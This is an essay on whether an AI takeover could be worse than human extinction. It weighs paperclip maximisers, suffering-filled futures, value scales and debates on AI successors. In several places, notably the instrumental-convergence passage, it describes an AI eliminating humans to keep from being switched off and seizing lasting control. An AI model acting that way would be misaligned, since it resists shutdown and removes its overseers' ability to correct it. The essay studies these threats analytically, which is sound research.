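# Could AI takeover be worse than extinction? Comparing lost potential, lasting dystopia and futures full of suffering

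## What is the difference between losing the future and getting a terrible one?

An AI takeover is an event in which an AI system, or a small group of people using one, gains lasting control over the future against everyone else's will. Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole have discussed the possibility for more than twenty years, often alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and often as another way humans might go extinct. But the value of the outcome would depend on what the AI did with the Earth, and later with the other planets and stars it controlled.

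Three possible outcomes of an AI takeover show the difference. In the first, the AI kills everyone and turns every planet it reaches into paperclips, and no conscious being ever lives there again. In the second, the AI also displaces humanity, but it builds a civilisation of machine minds whose lives are long, varied and happy. In the third, it covers the same planets with computers that run vast numbers of minds, most of which suffer intensely for as long as they exist. All three could count as existential catastrophes (roughly, events that end humanity or permanently destroy most of the value its future could have had), because humans lose their future for good in each. But the second might be a good future by any impartial standard, while the third looks worse than no future at all.

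### How an AI could end up making paperclips

The first case is the standard example in the field, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and the machine ends up with making paperclips as its top goal. It then turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Paperclips stand for anything worthless that an AI might produce without limit because its goal has nothing to do with human values. Nobody expects this particular accident. Such a machine is called a misaligned optimiser, a highly capable AI that steers the world towards goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse.

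*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a very intelligent machine could still pursue a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Because that skill can serve any end, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. There are a few exceptions. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis holds even if some moral truths would motivate any fully rational being, because a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack the ability to grasp those truths. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and it gives no estimate of how often developers would end up with a paperclip maximiser rather than something kinder.

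A companion thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why people die in the story. Whatever an agent's final goal, the agent is more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps that goal and acquires resources. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the familiar argument that a paperclip maximiser might, without malice, eliminate humans to prevent them from switching it off, or use their bodies as raw material. Kasirzadeh also describes how many smaller harms from AI could weaken markets, democratic institutions and social trust until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. That would be an existential catastrophe caused partly by AI, but not a takeover, because nobody would be left in control of the future.

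### How much there is to lose

A paperclip maximiser would use up far more than the Earth. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use, and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates how much human life it could support. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, about 10^18 years of human life are still to come. Bostrom's lower bound for the reachable universe is about 10^34 years, ten thousand trillion times as much.

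The resources we could ever reach shrink slightly each year as distant galaxies recede. Ord (2020) estimates in *The Precipice* that we lose about one part in five billion a year, so a century of delay would mean losing roughly one part in fifty million. Who or what ends up in charge of the rest matters far more than a delay of that length.

These figures count for something only if it is a loss when people who could have lived never do. The best-known argument that it is comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, on the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and The New York Review of Books retells it in a review of Ord's book. Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes:

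1. peace;
2. a nuclear war in which 99 percent of people die;
3. a nuclear war in which everybody dies.

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought each was clearly worse than the one before and asked which of the two differences was greater. He guessed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99 percent war. They would be right if only deaths counted, since with eight billion people alive, the 99 percent war would kill about 7.9 billion and the war that kills everyone only 80 million more. Parfit still thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the surviving one percent could rebuild, and killing them would prevent all later generations from existing.

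Parfit's guess about most people has held up. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) put the comparison to British participants, with 80 percent dead in the middle case instead of 99. Of the 213 who saw the plain version and ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 50 (23 percent) judged the step from the middle case to extinction to be the larger one. Half did in a second group, which the researchers reminded of the long-term consequences. In a third group, which read that the survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future better than the present in every conceivable way, 77 percent did. Among American participants, the figures for the three groups were 19, 39 and 67 percent. So people can be persuaded of Parfit's answer, and the promise of a good future persuades most of them. The experiment didn't describe a bad future to any group, so it doesn't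 show how many people would prefer extinction to one.

Not everyone thinks extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which 66 to 70 percent of American and Chinese participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Between 21 and 27 percent said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good.

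This doubt has a principled version. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the enormous badness of extinction follows naturally if the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which tie value to what is good or bad for particular people. Someone with such a view may see little to regret in the paperclip universe beyond the deaths of those now alive. The universe of suffering minds is harder for them to dismiss because it contains victims.

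The reviewer in The New York Review of Books has a different objection, about what follows if lost lives get full weight. Suppose humanity faces a one in six risk of extinction every century. Its expected future is then six centuries long. Halving the risk for good adds six centuries, and halving it again adds another twelve, so the more the living have already sacrificed, the more they seem obliged to sacrifice next. This is awkward for anyone who wants to derive duties directly from the size of the future. But it doesn't show that the loss would be small, and we can compare kinds of future without settling how much anyone must give up to influence them.

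### What the definitions put together

The term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines it as a risk whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The loss of potential must be permanent, so Bostrom classes a Nazi-style world regime lasting ten years as an endurable disaster, despite its horror, because humanity could eventually recover.

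Bostrom then sorts the risks into four groups. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into anything more advanced. In a shriek, an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what would be possible and desirable. In a whimper, the things people value gradually disappear. A superintelligence that wipes out humankind while solving a mathematical problem is a bang, while one that takes over and pursues the faulty goals it was given is a shriek. A stable, repressive world government is also a shriek. Bostrom remarks in passing that a world run by a single computer copy of a human mind could be "worse than worthless", but the scheme has no separate group for such worlds.

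Later definitions kept this breadth. Bostrom's 2013 version covers premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for "desirable future development". Ord's is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and he lists three forms it could take: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, which he describes as a world "with little or no value". Ord's definition covers both worlds whose value is zero or slightly above it and worlds full of torment, whose value is far below zero.

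This is easiest to see when the definition has numbers in it. Greaves argues that "potential" cannot mean the best future still possible, since a world dictatorship with a one percent chance of being overthrown would then leave humanity's potential intact. It is better to speak of expected value: the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, all added together. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe on this approach if

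V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X))

where V is the expected value of the future before the event, V(C) its expected value given the event, V(X) its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once, and α a large fraction such as 0.9.

Suppose V is 100 and extinction leaves an empty universe, worth 0. If α is 0.9, any event that leaves the future worth less than 10 is an existential catastrophe. Takeovers that leave it worth 5, 0 and −1,000 all count, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them. Greaves notes that an AI takeover need not be an existential catastrophe, even if humans die out and the AI itself feels nothing, provided the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings with high welfare.

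The inequality also assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, as Greaves acknowledges. If the future were likely to contain more misery than happiness, V would be negative, extinction would be an improvement, and the benchmark would pick out the wrong events. Bostrom similarly acknowledged in 2002 that counting extinction as a disaster assumes it is not worse to be alive than not.

### Risks of suffering

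Two further terms refer specifically to outcomes with negative value. Max Daniel defined the first, s-risk, in a talk published as the Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017). It means a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Such suffering could occur without anyone intending it. In one of Daniel's examples, a paperclip maximiser might run simulations of conscious beings to learn something useful for making paperclips.

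Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, but qualified the claim because astronomical suffering might not prevent humanity from fulfilling its potential. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and the rest full of happiness, the suffering would be astronomical, but people who think the happiness outweighs it could regard such a universe as the fulfilment of humanity's potential. Greaves gives another example, in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment, then dies, and history proceeds as normal from 2200 onwards. Greaves calls the case unrealistic, but it shows that an s-risk need not involve any permanent loss.

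The overlap with extinction is also only partial. The table gives AI examples of each combination from *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish.

| | Humanity goes extinct | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Astronomical suffering** | AI wipes out humans and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
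| **No astronomical suffering** | AI wipes out humans | AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth without immense suffering |

The second term, hyperexistential risk, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* defines it as the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky needed the term for a principle about keeping AI designs well away from such outcomes. Whether an outcome qualifies depends on how it compares with the first of the three futures above, whereas an s-risk depends only on the amount of suffering.

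ignoranceprior and colleagues suggest that all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential, on the ground that a universe tiled with severe suffering would be worse than death. That holds for the tiled universe. It fails for the universe that is three quarters happy, at least for anyone who thinks the happiness makes up for the suffering and would therefore prefer it to paperclips. They are less sure of the converse, and rightly so. An AI that kept today's eight billion people alive in agony for a month, then killed them and made paperclips, would have done worse than one that killed them quickly. A month of agony for eight billion is still small next to all the suffering in the history of life on Earth, so this outcome is hyperexistential without being an s-risk.

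### The question

Judging how bad a takeover would be therefore requires a number, and none of these labels provides one. On the scale used here, zero is a future with no conscious life anywhere in the reachable universe, better futures are above zero, and worse ones are below it. The next problem is how far such different futures fit on a single scale. The main question is whether the expected outcome of a takeover is near zero, above it or below it. The deaths of everyone now alive hardly affect the answer on this scale, because eight billion people losing fifty years each would lose a total of 4 × 10^11 years of life, while the future could contain at least 10^34.

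Rare outcomes can greatly affect the expected value of a takeover. Suppose, using invented figures, that a takeover has a 90 percent chance of leaving an empty universe worth 0, a 9 percent chance of a thriving machine civilisation worth 50, and a 1 percent chance of a universe of suffering worth −1,000. The expected value is 4.5 − 10, or −5.5. If the chance of the worst case fell to 0.1 percent and the chance of an empty universe rose to 90.9 percent, the expected value would be +3.5.

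## How can such different futures be put on one scale?

Calculating an expected value requires a number for every outcome, but it is easier to start by ranking the outcomes. In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted possible futures into seven bins. Each bin describes what happens across the whole region of space that life from Earth could reach without crossing the borders of an alien civilisation.

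| Bin | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95 percent of the value the future could have had |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as a universe full of glorious, merely human civilisations in which far fewer bad things happen for no reason |
| Pretty good | Worse than a weak utopia, but at least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
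| Conscious meh | Worse than "pretty good" but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not close to the worst possible |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

A universe of paperclips is an "unconscious meh". A civilisation of happy machine minds belongs in one of the top three bins, and a universe of minds in torment is a dystopia. The empty universe, which is also the zero point here, marks the border between meh and dystopia. "Meh" covers a wide range, from zero up to a universe packed with fairly happy modern lives, and includes a universe in which joy only just outweighs misery.

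A strong dystopia would be immensely worse than a weak one, which may be only slightly worse than nothing. The strong kind would require something that searched for the worst possible arrangement of matter, and Soares, who assigned rough probabilities to the bins, gave it almost no probability. An AI could have goals so bad that an empty universe would be preferable without wanting the reverse of everything humans want. "Worse than extinction" therefore covers everything from slightly below zero to the physical minimum, so the phrase alone is little help in estimating how much such an outcome would add to an expected value.

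The top bin's "95 percent of the value" also assumes that we can measure how much value a future has, not just rank it against others. Someone who knows only that utopia is better than paperclips, and paperclips better than torment, cannot work out whether a 90 percent chance of utopia is worth a 10 percent chance of torment.

### Measuring with gambles

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, compares gambles to measure how much better one future is than another. If a 50–50 gamble between a eutopia (a near-best future) and near-term extinction is better than having some future F for certain, the eutopia is by definition more than twice as good as F.

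Other odds give other distances. Let extinction have the value 0, on the assumption that nothing of moral value replaces humanity. Let the best feasible future have the value 1, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Then find the probability p at which F is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The value of F is

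v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If F is as good as a 30 percent chance of the best future and a 70 percent chance of extinction, its value is 0.3.

The method comes from expected utility theory, and it works for anyone whose rankings of gambles meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
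- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third outcome, with the same probability, into two gambles does not change which is better.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person who meets these conditions ranks gambles by expected value on some numerical scale. Only the scale's zero and unit can be chosen freely.

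Health economists have long measured illness in this way. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, a 2025 study of brain tumour patients' symptoms, used the usual procedure. People compared a period of ill health with a gamble between perfect health and immediate death, and the value of the ill health was the probability of perfect health at which they were indifferent between the two. A state worse than death requires a different comparison. In *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data*, respondents who considered a state worse than death compared certain death with a gamble between full health and that state.

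The same question works for a terrible future T. Extinction is now the certain option, and the gamble offers the best feasible future with probability p and T otherwise. If the two are equally good, then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × v(T) = 0, so v(T) = −p / (1 − p)

A person who is indifferent at a 50 percent chance of the best future values T at −1. Someone who needs a 90 percent chance values it at −9, and someone who needs 99.9 percent values it at −999. T's value falls without limit as the required chance approaches 100 percent.

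Health researchers usually set a lower limit on scores. The SF-6D researchers recorded −p instead of −p / (1 − p), so an answer of 99.9 percent became −0.999 and no state could score below −1. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, calls this limit rather arbitrary and says it is meant to stop a few very low values from dominating the average. But in comparisons of long-term futures, people disagree about whether a few very bad outcomes dominate the average, and a limit of −1 would settle that question by convention.

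Schneider doesn't deny that some people would rather be dead, but objects mainly to outsiders deciding it for them. In the British values, which come from the general public, 84 of 243 describable health states score below death. When Swedish researchers asked about 45,000 people to value the state they were in, no state scored below zero, and the lowest value was 0.34. The objection applies particularly to weak dystopias, because people alive today might give a negative score to a strange civilisation whose members were glad to exist. But the members' own judgement isn't decisive either. Forethought's researchers note that future people could engineer their preferences to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

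### Surviving and flourishing

Assigning numbers to futures lets us compare how much different improvements matter. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) splits the expected value of the future into two factors. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. If failing to survive has a value of zero, the expected value of the future is S × F.

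MacAskill illustrates this with survival (S) at 0.8 and flourishing (F) at 0.1, which gives an expected value of 0.08. Raising survival to 1 would add 0.02, while raising flourishing to 1 would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing to just 0.125 would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

The ratio is sensitive to the inputs. It is less than 2 if S is 0.65 and F is 0.5, but 9,801 if S is 0.99 and F is 0.01. It also compares only the size of the two problems, and MacAskill thinks flourishing is probably harder to make progress on.

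In a supplement, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell also argue that preventing catastrophe is less valuable if catastrophes are more likely in worlds that would have gone badly anyway. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 0.19 and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 0.01 and a 38 percent risk. The averages are still 0.1 and 20 percent. But 95 percent of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the futures saved by preventing them are worth only 0.019 on average. This makes preventing catastrophe about a fifth as valuable as it first looked.

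All of these figures depend on the zero. Suppose that takeover by an AI is the only threat to survival, and let N be the average value of the futures that follow one. The full formula is

expected value = S × F + (1 − S) × N

and preventing takeover for certain gains (1 − S) × (F − N). With S and F at 0.8 and 0.1 as before, the results are:

| Average value of a takeover (N) | Expected value of the future | Gain from preventing takeover | Gain from perfect flourishing |
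|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| −3.5 | −0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| −10 | −1.92 | 2.02 | 0.72 |

The ratio falls from 36 to 6 when N is −0.5. The two gains are equal when N is −3.5, and preventing takeover matters more when N is below that. N can be this low even if the typical takeover isn't terrible, because rare outcomes can dominate an average. One universe worth −350 for every 99 empty ones would bring the average to −3.5.

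MacAskill and Trammell avoid a negative N by saying that humanity fails to survive only if the future's value is certain to be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A takeover that led to suffering on a vast scale therefore counts as "survival" with extremely poor flourishing, which they admit can be unintuitive. The arithmetic is still correct, but F now averages very different futures. It could be 0.1 because every surviving future is worth 0.1, or because 99 percent of them are worth 0.2 and 1 percent are worth −9.8. In the second case, preventing the rare disasters would almost double F. MacAskill and Trammell also assume that F is positive.

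### How much does size matter?

In a milder hypothetical takeover, the AI leaves humanity the solar system and uses nearly everything else to make paperclips. People there build what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, without war and with very little suffering. Humanity loses the rest of the reachable universe, with its roughly 10^22 stars.

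On a linear view, value is proportional to the resources put into good things, and each region of space adds its own amount regardless of what happens elsewhere. If humans had one star out of 10^22 and used it as well as possible, they would achieve about 10^−22 of the value available. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of that value.

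A logarithmic scale counts factors of ten, so there are 22 steps from one star to utopia's 10^22 stars. A civilisation with 10^11 stars, very roughly a galaxy, is 11 steps up, or halfway to utopia. On the linear scale, it scores one hundred-billionth of what utopia does, almost the same as a future of paperclips. Two people could agree on every fact about the galaxy-sized future and still disagree about whether it was a partial success or a nearly total loss.

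If value is linear in stars, only the linear scale ranks gambles correctly. A one in a billion chance of 10^22 stars has an expected value of 10^13 stars, a hundred times as much as a guaranteed 10^11, even if losing means extinction. The logarithmic scale also cannot show zero or negative numbers, so it cannot include the paperclip universe or a universe of torment.

Many people will find that gamble absurd. They can reject it by denying that value is linear. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) discusses views on which value is bounded, which means that it approaches a ceiling however large and happy the future becomes. A simple version is

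V = tanh(W / k)

where W is the total welfare in the future and k determines how soon the curve flattens. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off just below 1. If a common-sense utopia has welfare equal to k, its value is 0.76, and all the other stars together could add no more than 0.24. This fits the common intuition that nothing could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1 percent chance of it and a 99.9 percent chance of extinction. On such a view, the takeover that spares the solar system is a good outcome. On a linear view, it is barely better than one that kills everyone.

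Bounded views run into a problem if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe probably contains vast numbers of alien civilisations too far away to affect, so humanity can move the total only along a tiny stretch of the curve. A tiny stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so the view becomes linear in practice. To keep the intuition about the common-sense utopia, the ceiling has to apply to the difference that humanity makes.

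A limit on how bad things can get is much harder to defend. Forethought's researchers describe a "common-sense infernotopia", in which the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose this future is coming, and a new technology would either end civilisation painlessly first or produce an infernotopia with ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of the larger infernotopia is below 10 percent. That seems about right, and the same reasoning applies to each further tenfold increase. If there were a limit, further increases would eventually make the outcome almost no worse.

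But suppose that value has a ceiling and no floor. If a common-sense utopia around one star is already close to the ceiling, and misery grows in proportion to the number of stars, the worst feasible future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Any probability of that future greater than about one in 10^22 would make the expected value of human survival negative. Extinction would then seem better than survival, even to someone who thought that a good future was almost certain. The ceiling and the lack of a floor are each plausible, but this consequence makes them hard to accept together.

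Someone unsure which view is right can average across several. Moorhouse and MacAskill give illustrative values for four futures under each of three views, and the last column averages each future's values across the three views with equal weight.

| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
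| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

One of the three views accounts for almost all of the −3,334. But averaging them this way treats the distance from extinction to the best future as equally important on every view, which is only one way to make the columns comparable. Forethought's researchers test the alternatives on two policies. The cautious policy has a 90 percent chance of a common-sense utopia, 5 percent of eutopia and 5 percent of extinction. The ambitious policy has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, 20 percent of extinction and 10 percent of dystopia. With the method in the table, the ambitious policy is far worse than extinction. If the researchers instead match the views in pairs, using the judgements that each pair shares, the ambitious policy scores much higher than the cautious one. There is no agreed way to choose between the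 methods.

### Total suffering or the balance?

A universe could contain 10^40 flourishing beings and 10^30 suffering ones, with each sufferer as badly off as each of the others is well off. The sufferers would outnumber the people alive today by more than 10^20 to one. Because ignoranceprior and colleagues define s-risks by the amount of suffering, an event that led to this universe would count as one. But only one being in ten billion would be suffering, so if happiness and suffering count equally and simply add up, the universe would have 99.99999999 percent of the value it would have had without the sufferers. Suffering would need about ten billion times the weight of happiness to bring the total down to zero.

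If we remove the flourishing beings, total suffering stays the same, but the universe is now far below zero on any view that counts suffering as bad. So to judge whether a takeover is worse than extinction, we need to know the balance of flourishing and suffering, not just the total amount of suffering.

Bounded views complicate the balance, because the ceiling can apply before or after subtracting the bad from the good. Suppose that value levels off at around a hundred billion flourishing lives, the population of a common-sense utopia. The universe with both groups then has the following values:

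- **About 1**, if we subtract the suffering from the happiness first and apply the ceiling to the result.
- **About 0**, if we apply a ceiling to the happiness and an equally distant floor to the suffering, and then add the two.
- **About −10^19**, if the happiness has a ceiling but the suffering has no floor, and a hundred billion suffering lives count as −1.

The three calculations give the same universe a value that is nearly perfect, worthless or appalling, even though they all treat one happy life and one miserable life as equal and opposite when numbers are small. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to count good and bad separately. Doing so makes the result extremely sensitive to suffering, since misery in just one star system out of 10^22 would be enough to remove at least half of the future's potential value.

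Subtracting first also has a strange result. Suppose happiness and misery cancel exactly across millions of galaxies, so that their total value is zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around one more star would raise the total most of the way to the upper bound. It is hard to believe that so small a change could turn a future no better than extinction into a great one. The linear view avoids both problems, but anyone who adopts it must accept the gambles that people adopt bounded views to avoid.

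### Can one scale hold everything?

Some futures may not be comparable at all. One future might be a universe of machines in constant bliss, without knowledge, friendship or freedom, and another a civilisation of people who have all three but are often unhappy. A hedonist, who thinks only the quality of experience matters, can rank them. Someone who values both pleasure and achievement may judge neither better. They needn't be equally good either. If they were, a little extra bliss would make the machine universe better than the civilisation, yet it may still seem no better. In that case completeness fails, and no single probability p gives the value of either future.

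MacAskill acknowledges that completeness, the assumption that any two futures can be compared, is a very substantive one. Even without it, measurement is sometimes possible, since the philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that some incomplete rankings still allow it. One could also give a future a range of values instead of a single number. If every reasonable way of weighing pleasure against achievement puts a future between 0.1 and 0.6, it is still better than an empty universe, which scores zero. But the range might include zero for a machine civilisation with great achievements and a great deal of suffering, and then there may be no fact about whether that takeover was better or worse than extinction.

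Another doubt is that choices between gambles may partly reflect caution about risk. Suppose a person prefers extinction to a gamble with a 99 percent chance of the best future and a 1 percent chance of torment. The formula then gives the torment a value below −99, even though the person may have refused partly out of caution. Some philosophers think it is rational to give worst cases more weight than their probability alone would give them, so they reject the independence condition. On their view, the gamble method can exaggerate how far below zero a terrible future is.

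Others object that morality is mainly about rights and duties, not about producing the most valuable world. The scale is compatible with this view, because it ranks outcomes without requiring anyone to bring about the best one by any means. Someone can think that extinction would be better than a universe of torment and still think it would be wrong to kill people to prevent that torment. A more radical objection is that no outcome is better or worse than another. MacAskill replies that even someone who believes this needs some substitute for "better" to say that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion slightly unhappy people. That reply is enough to defend the order of the seven bins, but not the numbers assigned to them. Someone who accepted only the order could say that a universe of torment is worse than an empty one, but not how unlikely the torment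 would have to be for a good chance of utopia to make up for it.

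## Would an AI that took over create anything of value?

An AI in control of the reachable universe would arrange it to suit its own goals, so the value of a takeover depends mainly on what those goals are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect them to leave the universe close to zero. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they picture a region of space ten thousand years from now in which machinery encloses every star to harvest its energy, and nobody is happy about any of it. Their argument has four premises:

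1. A good future needs many specific ingredients.
2. Those ingredients will last only if something powerful wants them for their own sake.
3. Training does not reliably produce an AI that wants them.
4. A strong optimiser turns everything it controls to its own goals, and so clears away whatever it does not value.

### From fragile values to an empty universe

Yudkowsky calls the first premise the fragility of value. He lists ingredients of value, including conscious beings, enjoyable experiences, variety, learning, free choice, and pleasures that concern something outside one's own head. A future could have most of these and still lose most of its value, just as dialing nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly does not connect you to someone 90 percent like your friend. An AI that cared only about happiness might cover the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that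 can feel pleasure, each feeling as much pleasure as it can forever. Yudkowsky and Soares would regard that as a tragedy compared with the richer future it replaced.

A hedonist would put the same future near the top of the scale, and someone who also values variety and friendship might still place it well above an empty universe. The fragility of value explains why a takeover would probably miss the best futures. It doesn't reduce the value to zero unless the AI also leaves out conscious happiness altogether, and whether the AI would do that depends on the other three premises.

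Happiness might survive without anyone wanting it if it were useful, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it would be. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, chose its moves by estimating how likely they were to win, and pleasure and pain would not have made it more efficient. In the 2000s, many enthusiasts wrongly insisted that the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who think advanced reasoning requires consciousness are making a similar mistake. They present this as their best guess, since nobody understands consciousness well enough to be confident.

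The third premise is about gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no law that makes this procedure tend to produce minds that care about others or want to preserve happiness. When pressed for a number, they put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at "significantly less than 50 percent", and the chance that it would care about happy experiences even lower.

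Those odds leave room for more value than the picture of dark, enclosed stars suggests, because that empty universe is only their prediction of the most likely result. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the AI wants happy minds, and that the resulting future would be worth 0.3 on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. The takeover then has an expected value of 0.03, even if every other outcome is worth nothing. That is 97 percent less than the best future, but in a universe this large it is still far more than zero.

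Soares illustrates the fourth premise with a parable about an AI with complicated goals. It burns every human for fuel, then builds galaxies full of puppet shows. The puppets are vaguely human, no two make the same sounds, and their dances satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. Nobody is watching, because the AI never had feelings and long ago took itself apart to free up resources for more puppets. Soares is replying to people who expect the goals of real AIs to be messier than maximising paperclips. They may be right, but complex goals alone don't ensure that anyone will be there to enjoy the result.

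The AI in the parable doesn't care about humans at all. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that assumption is too confident. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he argued that an AI might care slightly about people, as humans do about weaker creatures, and leave them a tiny share of its resources. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. Soares replied that an AI might grant people's wishes in ways that ruined them, because helping another species well requires a very particular kind of care.

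Even one trillionth of the stars within reach would be ten billion stars. As with the earlier takeover that spares the solar system, humanity would have lost almost all potential value if value grows in proportion to the number of stars, but very little if value levels off early.

### Is this only a preference for humans?

Some people regard this worry as prejudice. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, given that humans succeeded earlier species. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

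Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another supplement to the book. They want humanity to build minds that surpass it one day, and they care about the welfare of any mind, whatever it runs on. They say it would be dystopian to lock the future into 21st-century values. They judge futures by cosmopolitan value, which includes the value of strange civilisations with lives and pleasures that no human could share. By that standard, the second of the three futures at the start, in which machines live long and happy lives, would count as a success.

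Yudkowsky and Soares expect a typical AI to fail by this standard too, because most possible minds are not cosmopolitan. An AI that cared only about titanium cubes would use up the resources that other civilisations needed, including any young alien societies it reached. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, the idea that a tolerant society can't survive if it lets the intolerant take control. A diverse universe might have room for a few cube-makers, but it would not stay diverse if one of them had absolute power.

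Soares adds that being cosmopolitan is different from averaging the goals of all possible minds. Someone who cares about all conscious beings will prefer a galaxy of flourishing aliens to a galaxy of cubes. This preference comes from human values, even though it isn't about humans, and aliens may not share it. In one of Soares's stories, humans meet the drones of an ant queen who is conscious herself. She would gladly kill all the humans for their resources, but trades with them because they are too strong.

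That deals with the charge of inconsistency, but a subtler version of the successor view remains. Christiano sums it up roughly as follows. Humans and AIs will want different things, and humans would naturally prefer to get their way. But humans shouldn't sacrifice an enormous amount for this or keep AIs as slaves forever, since they would object if the positions were reversed. Humans also benefited when their own ancestors' values gave way to new ones. Defenders of this view can accept that paperclips are worthless and deny that AIs will want anything so dull. The disagreement is then about which goals AIs will have and how much of their own future humans should risk to make sure of them.

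### When would an AI be a good successor?

Christiano made this question precise in 2018 by defining when an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what humans want, would be a good successor. Giving it control must be better than a gamble with a 90 percent chance of building an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth A, the successor must be worth more than 0.9 × A. He was mainly asking what the AI would do with the other stars and galaxies, not what would happen to people on Earth.

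Christiano distinguished an AI that deserves moral concern, because it can suffer or flourish, from an AI whose goals would lead to a good universe if it achieved them. The two are easy to confuse, but a conscious AI could be the first without being the second. He thought an automated PepsiCo spreading across the galaxies and maximising something like profit was just as realistic a picture as the one some people hold, in which AIs are humanity's children and we will be pleased with whatever they do. Such an AI might also be much better than a human at seeming human, which would make anyone who doubted its worth look heartless.

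But he also rejected the opposite view, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. His counterexample is a deliberately impractical way to build one:

1. Simulate the Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilisation.
2. Wait until that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours.
3. Show its members the real world and give them control of it.

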